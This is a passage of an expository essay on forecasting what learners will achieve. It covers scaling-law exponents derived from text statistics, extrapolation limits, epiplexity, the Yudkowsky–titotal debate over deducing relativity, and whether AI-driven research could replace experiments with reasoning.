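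For large language models, the most useful forecast is how much a model will improve with more training data. In experiments, the loss usually falls as a power of the number of training tokens $P$, toward some lower limit. This relationship is called a *scaling law*, and the power is its exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent from two properties of the text.

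The first is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. For every pair of tokens, the team compares how often one occurs $n$ places after the other with how often this would happen by chance. They summarize the resulting table by its largest singular value, which measures the strongest correlation pattern and falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.

The second is how much a longer context helps. Let $H_n$ be the lowest average log loss any predictor could achieve on the next token given the previous $n$ tokens. As $n$ grows, $H_n$ approaches a limit $H_\infty$, and the difference $H_n - H_\infty$ falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$.

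With only $P$ training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about $P^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $n$ stands out from the noise only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than this. The longest usable distance, $n^*$, therefore grows as

$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If a model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within this distance, its loss is close to $H_{n^*}$, and so

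$$\text{loss} - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column follows from the predicted exponents.

| Text | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Predicted exponent | Extra data needed to halve the excess loss |
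|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times as much |

The team then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The exponents estimated from these runs were consistent with the predictions for all eight points they used on WikiText, and for up to ten of the first twelve on TinyStories. But a small uncertainty in the exponent makes a large difference to the amount of data needed to reduce the loss. Within the stated error for WikiText, halving the excess loss could take from 65 to nearly 400 times as much data.

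In another test, they plotted separate learning curves for predictions from $n$ tokens of context, with $n$ = 1, 2, and so on. The theory implies that these curves should coincide after rescaling the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss by $n^{-\gamma}$. The rescaled curves coincided quite well, which is stronger evidence for the theory than a match in one slope.

One of the two measurements still requires training, although the abstract describes the theory as having no free parameters and nobody adjusted the exponent to match the scaling curve. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so counting can give $H_n$ only for very short ones. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of language models they trained on the same text. Different types of model gave similar values, which suggests that $\gamma$ describes the text and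 not the model. The team obtained $\beta$ by counting, although in WikiText the correlations fade in two stages and they used only the first, up to about 32 tokens.

The theory also assumes that the model learns quickly enough to use the available context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the theory to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which learn too slowly. They checked the assumption for transformers with contexts of up to 12 tokens. In artificial languages, convolutional networks can improve faster than the theory allows. Measurements of the text alone therefore don't determine the exponent for every model.

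*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies instead. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. The paper derives from this that a text's vocabulary grows as a power of its length, then that the text's entropy has a similar form, and finally that the loss follows a scaling law. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the paper leaves open why the entropy of real language behaves this way. Cagnetta and colleagues question how well this account captures connections between distant words.

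The three forecasts need different ingredients:

| | Kernel regression | word2vec | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Covariance of the images, and the target's polynomial coefficients | Frequencies of words and word pairs | Correlations between tokens, and the benefit of longer contexts |
| Derived | Error for each number of examples | Final embeddings and the order of learning | How fast the loss falls with more data |
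| Fitted | Nothing | Nothing | Two power laws, one of them from the losses of trained models |
| Main approximation | Nearly Gaussian data | Simplified loss and weights for word pairs | Fast learning within the usable context |
| Human labels | Needed for real tasks | Not needed | Not needed |

The two language results need no human labels only because the text itself contains the correct answers. Counts of which words occur together describe the relation between a model's input and its target. All three forecasts use information about this relation, so they are consistent with the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues.

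### What small training runs add

Engineers usually forecast the loss of a large model by training several smaller ones and extending the curve of their losses. This curve also indirectly measures how well the learner's bias fits the data. As in kernel regression, a steep learning curve suggests a good fit, even if nobody can list the patterns the learner favors. Unlike a covariance matrix, the curve reflects the labels and the whole training procedure.

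The difficulty is that different curves can look nearly the same over the range of the small runs. Suppose the true loss is $2 + 20P^{-0.185}$. The second row below shows a curve with a lower limit of 1.5 and an exponent of about 0.124.

| Training tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of 2 | 3.55 | 3.01 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| Lower limit of 1.5 | 3.55 | 3.04 | 2.66 | 1.87 |

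The curves differ by only one percent at 10 million tokens and agree at the other two small sizes. At a trillion tokens, their predictions differ by 0.25, which is twice the excess loss remaining on the first curve.

The curve can also change shape. In the earlier kernel example, the error for a badly fitting target rose before it fell. Anyone extrapolating from the early part of the curve would have expected the error to keep rising and abandoned the method too soon.

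Cagnetta and colleagues give reasons to expect similar changes in language models. A model with a fixed maximum context stops following the predicted curve once the usable distance approaches that maximum. And if correlations in WikiText fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, the theory's formula implies that the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts. Measurements of the text would reveal this change, which small training runs alone would miss. Cagnetta and colleagues tested usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, and they say it is an open question whether the theory holds for current models, which train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

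Practical forecasts from small runs have needed correction before. Kaplan and colleagues published influential scaling laws in 2020, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues revised their advice on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite further work from 2025 on how robust the revised laws are.

### Where prediction still fails

No current theory can calculate, from measurements of a dataset, what a deep network of practical size will learn from it. In kernel regression, the patterns are fixed and the data only determine how much weight each gets. A deep network builds new features during training, and these affect what it can learn next. The scaling theory avoids this problem by assuming that transformers learn whatever they need within the usable context. It predicts a rate of improvement, but not the features that produce it or the value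 of the loss, which also depends on $H_\infty$ and on a constant that can differ between architectures.

Predicting individual features is hard even in the word2vec model, where a formula gives all of them. The first components of the embeddings correspond to the recognizable topics of biography, government and geography. The words closest to the hundredth component are "doctor", "bar", "lives", "disc" and "oregon". Nobody would have guessed this feature, and it is hard to say what it represents. The results for transformers describe how whole groups of words are arranged. They don't predict what a particular unit in the network will respond to, or whether the network will acquire a particular skill.

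All three forecasts also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. For Teney and colleagues' pictures of a digit beside a photograph, a good theory of training might have predicted from the training images and labels that ReLU networks would use only the digit. But whether this shortcut fails depends on the test images. The networks did badly when the digit no longer matched the label, but would have done well if only the photograph had stopped matching. The training images are the same in both cases, so no statistic measured on them can distinguish the two.

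## Does such prediction need new observations, or only knowledge already held?

Every forecast in the last section used information about the world, such as labels or word counts. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can tell how well a learner will do without running experiments. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A learner predicts well only if its bias fits the world.
2. Logic alone does not reveal what the world is like.
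3. Anyone who forecasts a learner's success therefore needs empirical information.
4. They therefore need experiments.

The no-free-lunch theorems support the first three steps. The fourth doesn't follow, because people already hold a great deal of empirical information in datasets, scientific theories and memory. The argument needs a further premise, that the information the forecaster lacks is not already in these sources. The theorems can't establish this premise, because they concern what follows from a given set of examples, not which examples people already have.

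A forecaster can lack knowledge in several ways. Some facts are *unrecorded*, meaning that nobody has observed them or nobody kept the result. If no file contains the answers for the three open rows of the three-bit table, somebody has to observe them. Other facts are *unmeasured*, meaning that a stored dataset contains them but nobody has extracted them. The covariance of a collection of images is unmeasured until someone calculates it. Others are *uncomputed consequences* of data and code that people already have, such as a network's final weights before anyone trains it.

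Only unrecorded facts require new observation. Measuring a dataset is also a computation, but usually a small one, while a training run can take millions of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

A training run on stored data gives the researcher no new observations of the world, because the data, the code and the random numbers already determine the weights. If the test examples are also stored, the accuracy on them is already determined too. The run resembles an experiment in that the researcher sets it up and waits for a result that nobody knew, but the result comes from computation, as it does when a person multiplies two long numbers.

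### Which knowledge is missing?

Suppose a company has gathered its training text, set some aside for testing, and written the training code. The loss on the test text then follows from what the company already has, though nobody has computed it. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the scaling exponent partly from how fast correlations between tokens fade, which the company can also measure by counting in the text it holds. The no-free-lunch theorems don't imply that forecasting the test loss requires more data. But how well the model will answer users' questions next year depends on questions they haven't asked yet, and old questions help predict this only if the new ones resemble them.

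In a new field of science, unrecorded facts matter more. If nobody has tested how a new class of compounds affects liver cells, no stored table contains the labels. As with the randomly labeled images, the inputs alone don't determine how well a network will do. People may still hold some of the knowledge in another form, as uncomputed consequences of a theory. In principle, many properties of a molecule can be calculated from its structure using quantum mechanics, but chemists often measure them instead because the calculation would be too slow or too inaccurate.

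Data can also shift, so that a learner has to make predictions outside the range of its training data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, study how much the training data can reveal about what happens there. In their simplest example, the target function is either $\sin x$ or the polynomial

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

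Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the two curves differ by at most 0.007. At $3\pi$, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Suppose somebody has $n$ noisy measurements from inside the training range and wants to tell which of two candidates produced them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between the candidates inside the range, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the two candidates, any test picks the right one with probability at most

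$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 1/2 at zero toward 1. For the sine and the polynomial, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0015. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the limit is 53 percent with 100 measurements and 77 percent with 10,000. With a million it is practically 100 percent, and the best test reaches it. So data from inside the range can distinguish these two curves, but only in large amounts.

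A measurement outside the range can be far more informative. At $x = 5$, the curves differ by about 1.05. By a companion result in the same paper, choosing between them from a single measurement there, with the same noise, gives the wrong curve less than once in a million times.

More data from inside the range can't, in general, settle which candidate function is correct, because some candidates will always be too close together there for the data to tell them apart. Some functions even agree exactly inside the range and differ outside it, so no measurement inside can distinguish them.

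A learner that has to extrapolate therefore relies on its bias. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on noiseless values of $\sin x$. Its error was 0.3 percent inside the training range and 156 percent between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. When they gave an identical network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs in place of $x$, the error outside that range fell to 0.3 percent. The same change cut the error of TabPFN, the network for tables, from 226 percent to 0.1 percent without retraining. TimesFM, a pretrained model for forecasting time series, continued the curve roughly as a sine even when its data came from the polynomial.

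Whoever supplies $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ has to know or guess that the curve repeats, and this may be knowledge already held. Another of the paper's examples involves predicting how long planets around other stars take to complete an orbit, including orbits larger than those in the training data. By Kepler's third law, the logarithms of orbit size and period are related by a straight line. A straight line fitted to the logarithms followed the true periods on the larger orbits, while a network trained on the raw numbers departed from them. Here a seventeenth-century theory took the place of new measurements. Relying on it still means assuming that it holds for these planets, which is another induction.

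In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by acting and then adjusting itself to earn more reward, so its actions determine which data it gets. A forecaster can't measure the statistics of these data beforehand because they don't exist yet. But whether the forecaster lacks information about the world depends on what produces the responses to the program's actions.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess without seeing any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions. Everything AlphaZero learned about openings and tactics therefore followed from things people already had, but had not yet been computed. A robot learning to walk on real ground needs new observations, and so does a chatbot learning from its users. Existing logs show how people responded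 to earlier versions of the chatbot, but not how they would respond to new behavior.

### The cost of computing a consequence

People can hold information without being able to extract what it implies. The product of two prime numbers determines both of them, but if the primes are large enough, nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A forecaster with all the data and code for a training run may be in a similar position.

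Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can match any efficient learning algorithm. An algorithm is efficient here if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$. If such an algorithm reaches a certain accuracy on some class of problems, some network of moderate size reaches practically the same accuracy when trained this way.

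Abbe and Sandon arrange the initial weights of this network, rather than setting them at random, so that the weight updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm. The no-free-lunch theorems still apply, because arranging the weights this way builds in the other algorithm's bias.

Suppose a shortcut could forecast the result of every training run in far fewer steps than the run takes. Someone could then build a network that imitates any slow learning algorithm and use the shortcut to get the algorithm's answers early. But complexity theorists have proved that some problems solvable in about $n^3$ steps cannot be solved by any program in $n^2$, so there is little reason to expect a shortcut that works for all training. Abbe and Sandon don't draw this conclusion, and it is rough because the imitation adds steps of its own. It also leaves open whether shortcuts exist for networks that start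 from random weights, as nearly all networks do in practice.

For some kinds of training, there are shortcuts that predict the result without running it. The formula for word2vec is one, and a theorem by Abbe and Sandon provides another. In their setting, a network is trained to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of $n$ bits. Each training step averages the gradient over all possible inputs and adds a tiny amount of random noise. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the average gradient hardly depends on which parity is the target, and the noise hides the small difference that remains. For large $n$, no network of moderate size does noticeably better than chance after this kind of training, unless it runs for at least $2^{n/10}$ steps or uses enormous step sizes. Anyone who knows the theorem can therefore predict that an extremely long run within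 these limits will fail, without starting it.

A suitably built network can learn the same parities when it trains on one example per step, because the details of each example aren't averaged out. So a small change in the training procedure can determine whether a forecast is easy.

### Information for an observer with limited time

In standard information theory, computation can't create information. If a fixed procedure turns one file into another, the second file contains no more information than the first file and the procedure combined. By that standard, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues argue that this standard is wrong for anyone with limited computing time, and propose another.

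Let $X$ be the data and $T$ a limit on running time. Consider all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to possible data within this limit, and choose the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the expected number of bits needed to send the data to someone who has the program, as in the earlier example of sending the CIFAR-10 labels. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, and use it to measure the structure that the observer can find. They call the second term the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how random the data look to this observer.

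A *pseudorandom generator* shows how much the time limit matters. It is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string, say from 256 bits to a million. For an observer with unlimited time, who can try every seed, the string contains only 256 bits of randomness. But no efficient program can distinguish a good generator's output from coin flips, so for an observer with limited time, the same string contains nearly a million bits of randomness and almost no structure. Finzi and colleagues prove this for all efficient observers, if such generators exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but modern cryptography depends on it.

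Finzi and colleagues also tested the idea on *cellular automata*, rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbors. The team trained language models to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Training the language model | Randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
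| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor's value | Loss quickly reaches its optimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbor's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | No progress | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbor is 1 | Loss keeps falling slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

Simulating the automaton takes about the same work for each rule, but rule 15 has a shortcut. Each step moves the row one place to the right and flips every value. After 48 steps the flips cancel, so if the ends of the row are joined, the result is the starting row moved 48 places to the right. The models learned no such shortcut for rule 30. For rule 54 they gradually learned regularities that made the result partly predictable.

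Training runs may differ in the same way. The word2vec model is like rule 15, since a formula replaces most of the computation. Deep networks look more like rule 54. Nobody has a formula for their final weights, but people have found regularities, such as scaling laws, by observing many runs. These runs were experiments, but many of them showed only the consequences of stored data and code.

Epiplexity doesn't avoid the need for training, because even its simplest estimate, the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, requires a training run. A more rigorous estimate takes two to ten times as long.

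### A superintelligence and a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that somebody with vastly more computing power could learn a great deal from the data that people already have. In the story, stars all over the sky begin to flicker, one per second, and produce about four million bits in seven weeks. A civilization with an average IQ of 140 studies the pattern for years. One of its two leading theories is that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space.

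Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple.

He accepts that the data set a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But by this measure, even a small amount of data can be enough to make an initially improbable theory plausible. Turning a theory with a prior probability of $2^{-1000}$ into a serious contender takes about 1,000 bits, and a single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million.

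A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He points out that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity, just as a better camera doesn't help with the lens cap on. Under Newton's theory, two falling apples also attract each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a meter apart, the force between them is about $2.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons, whereas a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. In ten seconds, their attraction alone would move each apple by roughly a billionth of a meter. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because he didn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but either distance is far too small for a webcam.)

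The webcam shows that both apples accelerate downward at the same rate. That fits Newton's theory, but it also fits a camera aboard an accelerating spaceship, or a floor that pulls equally on everything. After the first few frames, more frames of the same fall add little. Physicists needed observations suited to the question. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects with a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance. The evidence for general relativity came from precise records of Mercury's orbit and from photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in his sample pictures are computer graphics, and that the code behind them includes neither Newton's theory nor general relativity.

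Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky writes mostly about thinking of the theory, while titotal argues that a superintelligence couldn't tell from a few frames that the theory is likely to be true. Thinking of a theory is a computation, and it can happen before the data arrive. As Yudkowsky notes, Riemann invented the geometry before Einstein had a use for it. But if two theories agree on everything anyone has seen, only a prior can favor one of them.

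A commenter on titotal's post argued that a superintelligence might find general relativity as simple as Newton's theory, in which case both should remain candidates. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down. The number of symbols depends on which mathematics one takes for granted, so this is the earlier problem about simplicity again.

Yudkowsky's own story supports titotal's view that data is needed. Its physicists spend ten years with two leading theories, one based on a five-dimensional space and the other on cellular automata. They can't rule out the automata theory until a second picture arrives from the stars, and a third picture forces a major change to the surviving theory's equations. The physicists had thought of the right kind of theory early, but they couldn't know it was right until more data arrived.

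Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why Plato, with unlimited computation, might have found the transformer. People developed much of today's machine-learning code through mathematical reasoning and work on old datasets, so somebody in 1960 could in principle have derived it. But that person could not have derived the unpredictable turns that art and politics have taken since, or what newer telescopes have recorded. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open how far the transformer's design is a historical accident rather than a consequence of the task of predicting language. If it is mostly an accident, Plato might have found a different design that works equally well.

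### Would abler researchers need fewer experiments?

If AI systems take over AI research, they could do far more thinking than human researchers do now, but their experiments would still take computer time. Many experiments in AI research are training runs on stored data, which are limited by computation rather than by a lack of information about the world. A more capable researcher could avoid some of these runs by measuring the data, proving a theorem, or choosing one small run that settles the same question as ten large ones. So someone who accepts the four-step argument need not expect the need for experiments to limit progress however capable the researchers become.

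How far this can go is partly an economic question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the *elasticity of substitution* between computing power and research labor. If it is above 1, more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer one eventually limits progress. The estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

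When Whitfill and Wu counted computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor could easily replace it. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity was $-0.10$. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace such experiments at all. They don't know which version is right. The data are also poor. For every company and year, they assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

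The second version of their model has a place for the kind of prediction discussed here. The number of large experiments a company can run is

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{train}}},$$

where $K_{\text{res}}$ is its computing power for research, $K_{\text{train}}$ is its computing power for training, and $x$ is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller experiments. If research gets a third as much as training and nobody can extrapolate, the company can afford only a third of one full-size experiment. If results from models a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, $x$ is 1,000 and the company can run the equivalent of 333. Whitfill and Wu treat $x$ as fixed, which they say would be the case if AI systems were no better at extrapolating than people.

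The claim that more capable researchers would need fewer experiments means that $x$ will rise. The evidence on forecasting gives some reason to expect this. For example, a theory that derives the scaling exponent from the text would help researchers choose between loss curves that look the same in small runs. But Cagnetta and colleagues have tested their theory only on small models, and nobody has shown how much $x$ could rise for the largest models through better reasoning.

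More recent work has not settled this question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list computing power for experiments, human labor and data among the possible bottlenecks. They estimate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and they see signs that this figure is increasing. They ask AI companies to publish how much of their research budgets goes to experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the computing power used to run automated researchers and leaves computing power for experiments to later work.

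An AI system's reasoning and its experiments can compete for the same chips. Suppose training a network takes 1,000 chip-hours. A forecast of the result that takes 50 chip-hours of reasoning and is nearly always right saves most of that computing power, but if an equally good forecast takes 2,000, training the network uses less. A more capable researcher might therefore still run many experiments because they take less computing power than predicting the results. But if neither existing records nor theory can settle how patients will respond to a new drug, a trial is still needed, however many chips are available.
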